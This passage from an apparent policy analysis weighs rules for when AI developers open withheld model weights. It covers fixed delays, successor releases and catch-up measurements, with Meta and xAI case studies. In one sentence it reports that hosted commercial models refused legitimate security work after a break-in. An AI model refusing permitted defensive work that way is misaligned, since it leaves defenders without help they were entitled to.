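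Arora et al. and Commey show how to derive a waiting period from its benefits and drawbacks. But Commey's calculation depends on quantities that nobody has measured, so a developer choosing a period today has to rely on judgment. It can at least state what the period is for, so others can debate whether the length suits that purpose.

### Exceptions that keep the deadline credible

A duty to publish on a set date needs a rule for stopping or postponing the release, but a loose rule would make the date mean little. Project Zero therefore allows only a few narrow exceptions.

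Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that misses the 90-day deadline can ask for a grace period if it will have a fix within another 14 days. If it needs longer, Project Zero publishes on day 90. The deadline shrinks to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw against real users, because those users need to know about it. The grace period is then three days.

Google has sometimes gone beyond these terms. Project Zero counts extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%. The best known extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, and brought the period to 216 days. The team publishes the number of extensions, so outsiders can see how rare they are.

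A developer could write similar exceptions into a promise to open weights. It might allow itself one 60-day extension for a named danger that it expects to resolve in that time, and publish every use of the exception. It could also shorten the wait if the weights leaked or an equally capable open model appeared. Project Zero publishes sooner when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because publication helps victims protect themselves. Evidence that people are already misusing a model would usually be a reason to wait longer, because opening the weights would probably give more of them access.

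Unlike a promise to release weights, the two software precedents also don't rely on action by the party that may want a delay. In vulnerability disclosure, the vendor often wants more time, but the finder controls publication. Under the Business Source License, users already have the code and the licensor has granted the later rights in advance, so the licensor doesn't have to do anything on the Change Date. The developer of a withheld model may profit from delay, and nobody else can get the weights until the developer releases them.

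### What a date makes easy

A fixed period is very easy to check. In the days before K3's release, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a public countdown to 27 July on the page where the weights would appear. Anyone could check the page that day to see whether Moonshot had kept its promise, without confidential test results, a benchmark or access to the company. The developer also can't move the date by influencing a capability test.

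Publishing the starting date also makes a deadline easier to follow. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, quotes a new policy under which Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. Users can then follow the deadline without learning how to exploit the flaw. A developer could just as easily announce the starting event for each model and the date its weights are due for release.

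A date also lets other people plan. Hosting companies can reserve hardware, researchers can schedule studies, and defenders know how long they have to prepare. Other release rules depend on a competitor's progress or the result of a test, so they can't give this much notice.

The date needs to come with a commitment on the licence. Moonshot promised in its launch post to release the weights by a set date but didn't say on what terms, and Willison discusses how the licence differs from the one for its earlier K2 model. The Business Source License avoids such surprises by naming the later licence in advance. MariaDB requires the later licence to be the GNU General Public License (a standard open-source licence), version 2.0 or later, or one compatible with it.

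### Equal time is not equal capability

A fixed delay doesn't specify how much AI will advance during the wait. One way to estimate this is with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a wait of *T* months.

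The table applies this formula to three trends from METR (2026) and two from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used METR's data to fit separate trends for open and closed models.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Closed models (Mozilla) | 5.5 months | 2.1× | 4.5× |
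| Leading models since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 2.6× | 6.9× |
| Open models (Mozilla) | 3.9 months | 2.9× | 8.4× |
| Leading models since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 4.1× | 17× |

If Mozilla's trend for closed models holds, a model opened after a year would handle tasks between a fifth and a quarter as long as the best closed model could handle by then. If METR's trend since 2024 holds, the fraction would be closer to one-seventeenth. A one-year rule adopted when progress was slow would therefore leave users of open weights much further behind if progress sped up.

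A developer that wanted to open each model once the frontier was two doublings ahead would wait about 13 months on METR's trend since 2019, 11 months on Mozilla's closed-model trend, and six months on METR's trend since 2024. It would have to revise the period whenever the pace of progress changed, and so would lose some of the certainty that makes a fixed date attractive.

The choice of trend matters more here than errors in timing the human workers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the doubling time of Mozilla's closed-model trend would put growth over a year between 4.0× and 5.4×. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them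 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range between 2023 and 2025, so trends that include those years may overstate how much harder the tasks became with each doubling. The latest models are also difficult to place on the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,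 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

The marginal risk of releasing the withheld model depends on defences and on what attackers already have, neither of which changes on a schedule. Knowing exactly how far the frontier had moved during the delay would therefore not be enough to determine that risk.

A fixed period can therefore be too long. According to UK AI Security Institute figures that Commey cites, leading open models in July 2026 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A six-month wait, which xAI promised for one of its models, would have ended before or around the time an open equivalent arrived in 2025. By mid-2026, the same wait could outlast the gap by up to two months, and a one-year wait could outlast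 it by five to eight months.

The period can also be too short. If open-source maintainers patch bugs at the rate estimated earlier, about 0.4 a year, roughly 82% of the reported bugs would still lack a patch after six months and 67% after a year. A developer bound to either date would still have to publish the weights, unless its exceptions covered unfinished defences.

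## Opening when a stronger successor is released

Under a successor trigger, a developer opens a model's weights once it has released a stronger model. The wait is about as long as the developer needs to release the next one, whether that takes three months or a year. Users of the open weights stay one generation behind in either case, whereas a fixed delay can leave them several generations behind when progress speeds up.

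There are two main arguments for the rule. One is that the old model has lost most of its commercial value, so the developer can afford to give it away. The other is that defenders can now use a stronger model than the one attackers will be able to download.

### What the old model is still worth

Many customers move to the new model when it comes out, so the developer loses less revenue by opening the old one. This makes a promise tied to a successor easier to keep than one tied to a fixed date, which may arrive while the model is still the developer's best product.

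An old model still has some value, though. The developer can keep selling it as a cheaper option, and other companies that host a free copy will compete with that. The licences on two opened models suggest that their developers were still worried about competition. Meta opened a version of its Muse Spark model in October 2026, but companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy it, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). xAI's licence for Grok 2 bars people from using the model to develop or train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, even though xAI had already released two newer generations.

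Developers lose the most from opening a model when its successor is only slightly better, because the open model is then a close substitute and could take many of the new model's customers. They therefore have the most reason to argue that an upgrade doesn't count as a stronger successor when the upgrade is minor.

### Whether defenders are better off

The argument about defenders is weaker. A new hosted model doesn't change what the old weights can do, and it hardly changes the marginal risk of publishing them, because an attacker would face safeguards and account checks on the new model but could strip the safeguards from the old one. The argument therefore depends on what defenders gain from the successor.

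Defenders gain nothing from a stronger successor they can't use. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta first offered outside developers its original Muse Spark only through a private preview for selected partners. A successor released that way wouldn't help a volunteer software maintainer who isn't a partner. A hosted successor may also refuse legitimate security work, as commercial models did after the Hugging Face break-in.

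The successor must also be better at the defenders' task, and a higher overall score doesn't guarantee that. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) promotes the company's newest model for personal and professional agents, memory and coding, with tests in law, finance and health. Coding is the closest of these to software defence, but a model that writes better programs isn't necessarily better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A stronger model offers little defence against some dangers. A better image generator doesn't protect people from sexual images that others make of them with the old one, and defence against engineered pathogens depends heavily on measures such as DNA screening.

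Defenders need time to put even a suitable successor to use. Meta released Muse Wonder three days before it opened the Muse Spark weights. At Commey's baseline speed for selected defenders, a given defender has about a 2% chance of deploying protection within three days. A successor trigger meant to help defenders therefore needs a further delay after the successor is released.

This argument also applies when the stronger model comes from another developer. If defenders can rent a better model from a competitor, they are already ahead of anyone using the withheld one. The argument would therefore allow every developer except the leader in the relevant task to release its weights immediately. Only the commercial argument gives a reason to wait for the developer's own successor.

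The successor can help attackers too. They could train the newly opened model on the successor's answers, or split a task between the two models.

### Meta's Muse Spark releases

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026 and said only that it might open future versions. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta withheld the weights because of safety concerns. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) reported that Meta planned a mix of open and closed models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had indicated that some of the largest would stay proprietary.

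The next steps came quickly:

- **5 August:** Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, also closed. The announcement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, calls it "a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1".
- **10 August:** Meta promised to open "a version of" Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. It also published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model.
- **By 26 August:** Meta's developer site listed Muse Spark 1.3 as the current version.
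- **12 October:** Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed and built on larger base models (a base model is what a developer has before the final rounds of training that shape its behaviour).
- **15 October:** Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, 71 days after the hosted launch of Spark 1.2 and 66 days after the promise.

The October dates look like the result of a successor trigger, but Meta had not announced one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to open it. Meta didn't mention a successor in that promise. Nor did its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the passage of his essay quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, where he says Meta will resume releasing "some open source models soon".

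Wang came closer to stating a rule after the release, when he told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This practice doesn't oblige Meta to open a model once a better one exists.

Meta's other models don't fit a successor trigger either. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* presents version 1.1 as building on 1.0, and 1.2 improved on 1.1. But Kitson counts Muse Spark Open as the second open model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, so 1.0 and 1.1 were still closed in late October. If Spark 1.3 counts as the successor to 1.2, Meta opened the weights at least 50 days late.

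Competition could also explain the timing. Reflection and Mistral had just announced scores for models whose weights they had not yet published, and Lambert observes that Meta released the weights of a smarter model first. Stronger open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had also been available since the summer. Even without Muse Wonder, a closed Muse Spark would have been hard to sell to customers who wanted open weights.

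Meta also didn't justify the release by the successor alone. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* had found the original model's remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, a hosted service. For the open version, Meta did more safety training and a new evaluation. *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) says the model met the company's thresholds for release, under a framework that covers the most severe risks. (Meta has promised its independent board the power to approve such criteria, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).) Meta had not published the full evaluation report by the day of the release, so outsiders could not examine it before the weights were released, which can't be undone.

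### Whether Meta opened the model it had hosted

The weights that Meta's engineers announced in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) are not exactly those of the hosted model. According to the announcement, Muse Spark Open builds on the August release, has extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without a host's filters, and shares a base model with Spark 1.3.

Some observers suspected that the published model was Spark 1.3, which Meta had damaged with the safety training. Lambert thinks it is much more likely to be a retrained Spark 1.2. If so, the extra training lowered its score by only one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. This small drop suggests that most of the model's ability survived, though the loss could be larger in a single field.

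Meta kept its promise, because it had promised only "a version of" the model, and the extra training had a good purpose. But researchers who want to study the model that people used in August can't be sure that results from the open version apply to it. Businesses that built products on the hosted Spark 1.2 would also need to test the open version before switching.

### xAI's Grok releases and promises

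Elon Musk's xAI came closer than Meta to announcing a successor trigger. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*, written when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, describes Musk's plan to open each model after completing the next one. This rule would be harder to check than one based on a public release, because outsiders can't see when a developer completes a model.

The company's record doesn't follow a consistent rule. The table compares its releases with the first model that could count as a successor.

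| Model | First possible successor | Weights published | Time from successor to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Grok-1.5, 28 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 11 days before the successor |
| Grok 2.5 | Grok 3, February 2025 | August 2025 | About six months |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Apparently not by early December 2026 | Almost 17 months so far |

xAI released Grok-1's weights and code under Apache 2, a standard open-source licence with few restrictions (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). But xAI had not fine-tuned the weights for any particular task. *Grok (xAI)*, on systems-analysis.ru, says that they were not the complete chatbot customers had been using, and that xAI announced Grok-1.5 after publishing them.

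In August 2025 Musk announced that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the older version number and says only that xAI trained and used the model in 2024. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* found no training code, data sheet or paper, and lists a model card that explains only how to run the model. Outsiders therefore have little information about which hosted version they have downloaded.

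In the same post, Musk promised that Grok 3 would be open source "in about 6 months", as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports. BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* (2025) puts the due date around February 2026. Under a successor trigger instead of this fixed delay, xAI would have had to open Grok 3 immediately, because Grok 4 was already out.

On 8 February, Musk renewed the promise by answering "Yes" when asked about making Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The article describes a pattern of xAI opening older models once newer ones are stable and gives Grok-1 as an example, but xAI opened Grok-1 before announcing any newer version.

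The company, by then called SpaceXAI, kept releasing stronger models. Axios covered Grok 4.5 in July (*Scoop: Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 in August (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). The company also published the code of Grok Build, its command-line coding tool, in July, but none of these releases included the weights of Grok 3. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, connects the code release to a backlash over the tool uploading users' files.

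About a year after the August 2025 promise, Reddit users were asking why the model was still closed, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. This source is a summary of a Reddit thread, so it is weak evidence, but a release would have been easy to notice. xAI appears not to have published the weights by early December 2026, which would make the release about ten months overdue by Musk's timeline.

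### Ways to game the trigger

A developer would game a successor trigger differently depending on whether it wanted to open the weights early or late. If the rule permits release after a successor, a developer that wants to undercut a competitor can easily call a minor update a successor and publish the weights. For example, Meta called Spark 1.2 an update to 1.1, but it could plausibly have called it a successor because the model had a new version number and much more training on coding.

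A developer that doesn't want to open a model's weights as required can avoid calling any later model its successor. It can describe each new model as an update to the old one, or start a new product line and argue that the two models serve different purposes. Meta could have said that Muse Wonder belongs to another family and doesn't replace Muse Spark. Nobody could disprove this unless the rule defined a successor by something other than its name.

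A developer can also hold back the successor. The developer might use the new model in-house, sell it to a few large customers under confidential contracts, or keep calling it a preview. This is expensive because the developer loses sales to competitors while it waits. The loss is smaller if a few customers bring in most of the revenue, or if the new model is most valuable for the developer's own research.

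Finally, the developer can release a successor on time but open something less than the old model. It could publish a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way, and its 30 billion parameters are less than 4% of Muse Spark Open's. A developer that had promised only to open "a version of" its model could claim that such a copy fulfilled the promise. A developer could also publish a base model without the training that made the hosted version useful, or the code of a related product. Musk's promise to make Grok 3 "open source" didn't specify the weights, the licence or the exact version.

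A cryptographic fingerprint, like those Anthropic uses for its vulnerability reports, would reveal some substitutions. The developer would publish the fingerprint of the weights when it launched the hosted model, and anyone could later compare it with the fingerprint of the download. But any retraining changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the developer had added useful safety training or deliberately weakened the model. To find out, outsiders would need to run the same tests on both versions while the hosted one was still available.

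### A testable definition of "successor"

A definition can prevent many of these tricks by ignoring names and asking what people can do with the new model. Suppose a developer has withheld model A. Its model B could count as a successor if it meets all four conditions:

1. Anyone who could buy hosted access to A has been able to buy access to B for at least 90 days, at a published price and without individual approval.
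2. B outperforms A by a stated margin on a set of general tests that the developer named when it launched A.
3. B also outperforms A on defensive tasks matched to each danger that led the developer to withhold A. A refusal counts as a failure.
4. The developer gave both models the same tools and the same budget of computing power in these tests.

The developer would then have to publish the weights of either A as hosted or a variant whose changes it disclosed and whose scores on the general tests stayed within a stated distance of A's. The rule would also need a final date, such as 18 months after A's hosted launch, because otherwise a developer that never released a successor could keep A closed forever.

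The margin in the second condition has to be larger than chance variation. Suppose A solves half of 200 test tasks. If the two results vary independently, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 5 percentage points, so B would have to solve about 60% to show an improvement at the usual 95% level. With 2,000 tasks, 53% would be enough. But a large test can also detect improvements too small to matter, so the rule also needs a minimum improvement. For example, it could require B's time horizon, as measured by METR, to be twice A's. On the trends in the previous section, the best closed models would take between three and six and a half months to improve that much. Given METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, the newest models would need a different scale.

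The choice of 90 days is a matter of judgment. In that time, 46% of selected defenders would deploy protection at Commey's baseline speed, and open-source maintainers would patch about 9% of reported bugs at the rate estimated earlier. A developer worried mainly about unpatched open-source software would need to wait much longer or make opening the weights conditional on patches.

Under this definition, Muse Wonder could not count as a successor to Spark 1.2 before 10 January 2027. Spark 1.3 could count as one by 24 November 2026 if anyone could buy it by 26 August and it was enough of an improvement. Meta would therefore have published too early under a rule that forbade release without a successor, but on time under a rule that only set a deadline. For Grok 3, the exact margin probably makes little difference, because xAI has released at least three newer models and the 18-month limit would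 have run out in August 2026 anyway.

Under this definition, the developer chooses the tests when it launches A, and it can pick ones on which it expects later models to improve quickly or slowly. Someone also has to choose the defensive tasks, and for dangers such as sexual images there may be none that a stronger model can do. In that case the third condition could never be met, and the release would depend on the final date or another rule.

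The definition also sets no limit on how dangerous A may be. If A can help a beginner make a biological weapon, a successor that is better at everything doesn't make A safe to publish. The rule compares two models from the same developer, and both may be too dangerous. A developer that releases successors faster would also open such a model sooner. Any duty to publish A after a successor is released therefore needs an exception for when tests show that A itself is too dangerous.

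## Measuring how far open models are behind

A catch-up trigger works only if someone measures how far open models trail closed ones. Several research groups and government institutes did this in 2026, and their estimates ranged from about two to about eight months.

### Looking back from an open model

Most of the estimates use the capability lag calculation described earlier. The analyst takes an open model's score on the day its weights appear, finds the first closed model to score at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases.

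*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that level. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323. When its weights came out on 1 December, it was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5, which had reached that level in June.

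By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177, although neither model had changed. A published model falls one more day behind every day, and so does the field until a better open model comes out. Suppose a new open leader appears every four months and is two months behind at release. Just before the next one comes out, it is six months behind, and the average over all days is four. It would be accurate to describe this field as two, four or six months behind. For a catch-up trigger, the lag at release matters most, because the trigger depends on the day an open model first reaches the withheld model's level.

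The score gap on a single day is another common measure. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by 31 points and Ergo trailed by 45. Points can't be converted to days at a fixed rate, because closed models improve in jumps.

Those jumps can also make an open model look equal to a closed model that is better. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January, its successor scores 340 in June, and an open model scores 305 in August. The June model was the first to reach 305, so the open model is two months behind. But it scores 35 points below the June model, so a developer withholding that model could not say that open models had caught up.

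The method also covers only levels that open models have already reached. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, nobody knows yet how long open models will take to repeat it.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Looking back over several years means comparing models that were given different tests. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version, so scores from different versions are not comparable. It lists nine tests for version 4.1.1, and according to Raschka, version 5.0 also has nine, in four equally weighted categories. yaroslavvb avoided this problem by using a single version for every model, but that version's tests are so hard for models from 2023 that those models all score near the bottom, in an order that is partly noise.

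Item response theory offers another solution. Psychologists developed it for exams in which students answer different questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple form of it, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

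A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI doesn't know any abilities or difficulties in advance, so it estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the results from 35 models and 15 tests.

A third model can link two models that have no test in common if it shares a test with each. Suppose model A solves 50% of an old test and model B solves 90%. Their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so B's odds are nine times A's. On a newer, harder test, B solves 20% and model C solves 50%, so C's odds are four times B's. If the questions within each test are equally hard, C's odds on any question are 9 × 4 = 36 times A's. CAISI's scale counts a tenfold increase in the odds as 400 points, which would put C about 620 points above A. This comparison depends on B's results, so if B's training data included the old test's questions, the scale would overstate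 C's lead over A.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar framework, which does not assume how fast abilities grow over time or with computing power. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also puts many tests on one scale. Epoch AI draws on outside leaderboards and on some scores that developers reported themselves. It adjusts multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, which turns 40% correct on a four-option test into 20%. The units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the measure of task length introduced earlier.

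The Progress Index that Raschka used is another item response estimate, which combines the firm's own tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

Mozilla instead compared the length of tasks that models can handle. Its separate trends for open and closed models showed open models about 4.4 months behind. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open ones.

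### Estimates from 2026

To get its four-month average, Epoch AI found the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method counts a plausible tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap in score was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the old rate of five points per doubling, an eight-point gap would mean that closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as open models can. That is well above Mozilla's figure of 1.74 times, possibly because the conversion is out of date.

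The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber abilities in two ways. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

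Two other groups measured cyber abilities. Lyptus Research timed human experts on security tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen security tests.

| Source | What it measures | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | At release, 4 November | 64 days |
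| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | At release, 1 December | 175 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average over all days | January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task length, from fitted trends | September | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | July | 4 to 7 months |
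| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability, from about fifteen tests | October | 6 to 7 months |

### Several lags for one model

Some of these differences come from measuring different models at different times, but the estimates also disagree about a single model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026. For each comparison, the table shows how long before that date the closed model rated about equal to GLM-5.2 was released.

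| Comparison | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results, quoted by CAISI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

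The choice of tests explains much of the spread. In PortBench, a private CAISI coding test, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6, which puts it more than four months behind on this test, at least twice the gap that Z.ai's own comparison implies. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, so its own four-month estimate may be too low.

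Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's three mathematics tests, all five listed models scored between 97% and 100%. An index with many such tests is a poor guide to which model is better at the hardest problems.

The lag also varies by field. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. Mozilla ranks it first in a website-building contest but 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 in professional knowledge work, so Fable 5's work should win about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was much wider in writing exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The strongest closed models achieved arbitrary code execution in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. A developer that withheld a model because it wrote exploits too well would learn little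 from a general index.

Even the cyber estimate for K3 is imprecise, because it comes from that one set of 41 tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April, CAISI estimated a general lag of about eight months, while AISI estimated a lag of five months on its short cyber tasks.

### Spending, secrecy and hardware

A model usually does better on a problem when it can use more tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. The Decoder reports that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened its time horizon on cyber tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus Research found that this horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the higher limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the tables above. A tester who gave the closed model five times as many tokens as the open one could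 therefore find a lag where none existed.

Equal token limits don't make a comparison neutral either, because tokens from different models cost different amounts. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model cost as much as one with Opus, so the lag may be shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has only been possible with more expensive models, so the date a closed model first reached a level may be a poor guide to when people could afford to use it at that level.

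Closed developers also have models that outsiders haven't seen. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. If the gap is counted from then, Amazon Ergo was 289 days behind at release instead of 175. The longer figure is a better guide to how far ahead Anthropic's researchers were, but the shorter one better reflects what customers could do, since they can't benefit from a model that only its developer can use.

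All the estimates use the best open model, which many people can't run or aren't allowed to use. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A public agency that isn't allowed to use Chinese models was therefore 177 days behind on 3 December, while an attacker with enough hardware was 93 days behind. Without the October releases from Meta and the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, by Lambert's count.

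Hardware makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A catch-up rule meant to address casual misuse might reasonably track those smaller models, while one meant to address criminal groups with rented servers would track the leading open model.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

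Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim of a shrinking gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each, because a test made for one era is a poor measure of models from another. In each era they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model, and they conclude that this time halves from one era to the next.

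Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the halving depends on which closed model starts the latest one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model of the reasoning era. They then took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, close to half as long, but six months to match GPT-5.2, a fall of less than a third. The choice of tests matters here too. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and o1-preview came out 130 days before that release. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still well short of o1-preview and count the gap as closed only in May, when DeepSeek released an improved version.

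*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin drew a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. When Dborin did the same for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

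Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, an AI vendor. Four of the 18 measures are composites, and some tests appear in two versions, so the average counts some results more than once. The date on which the forecast put the gap at zero has now passed, and Raschka's figures for that day put the best open model 93 days behind. Dborin and Raschka used different indices from the same firm, but a three-month gap is hard to reconcile with a forecast of zero. Dborin also doubted the forecast, and the flat average fits the other general estimates better.

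Mozilla's trends have a similar problem. If open models' task length kept doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, open models would close their 4.4-month gap in about 11 months and then take the lead. Nothing in the other data suggests this is about to happen.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months and seven ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025. Its later figures are slightly higher, at four months and eight points, though the difference in points is within the margin of error. Raschka put the lag of leading open models at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag has fallen since early 2025, but the latest figure is only a week shorter than the one for Llama 3.1 405B.

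Closed models have also improved since May, when the period covered by Epoch AI's average ended. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in the October issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on this index as well, it trails Fable 5.2 by eight points, the same gap as in the spring.

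The best evidence that the lag has narrowed comes from cyber tests. AISI chose its 70 short tasks so that it could compare models over time, and it found a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

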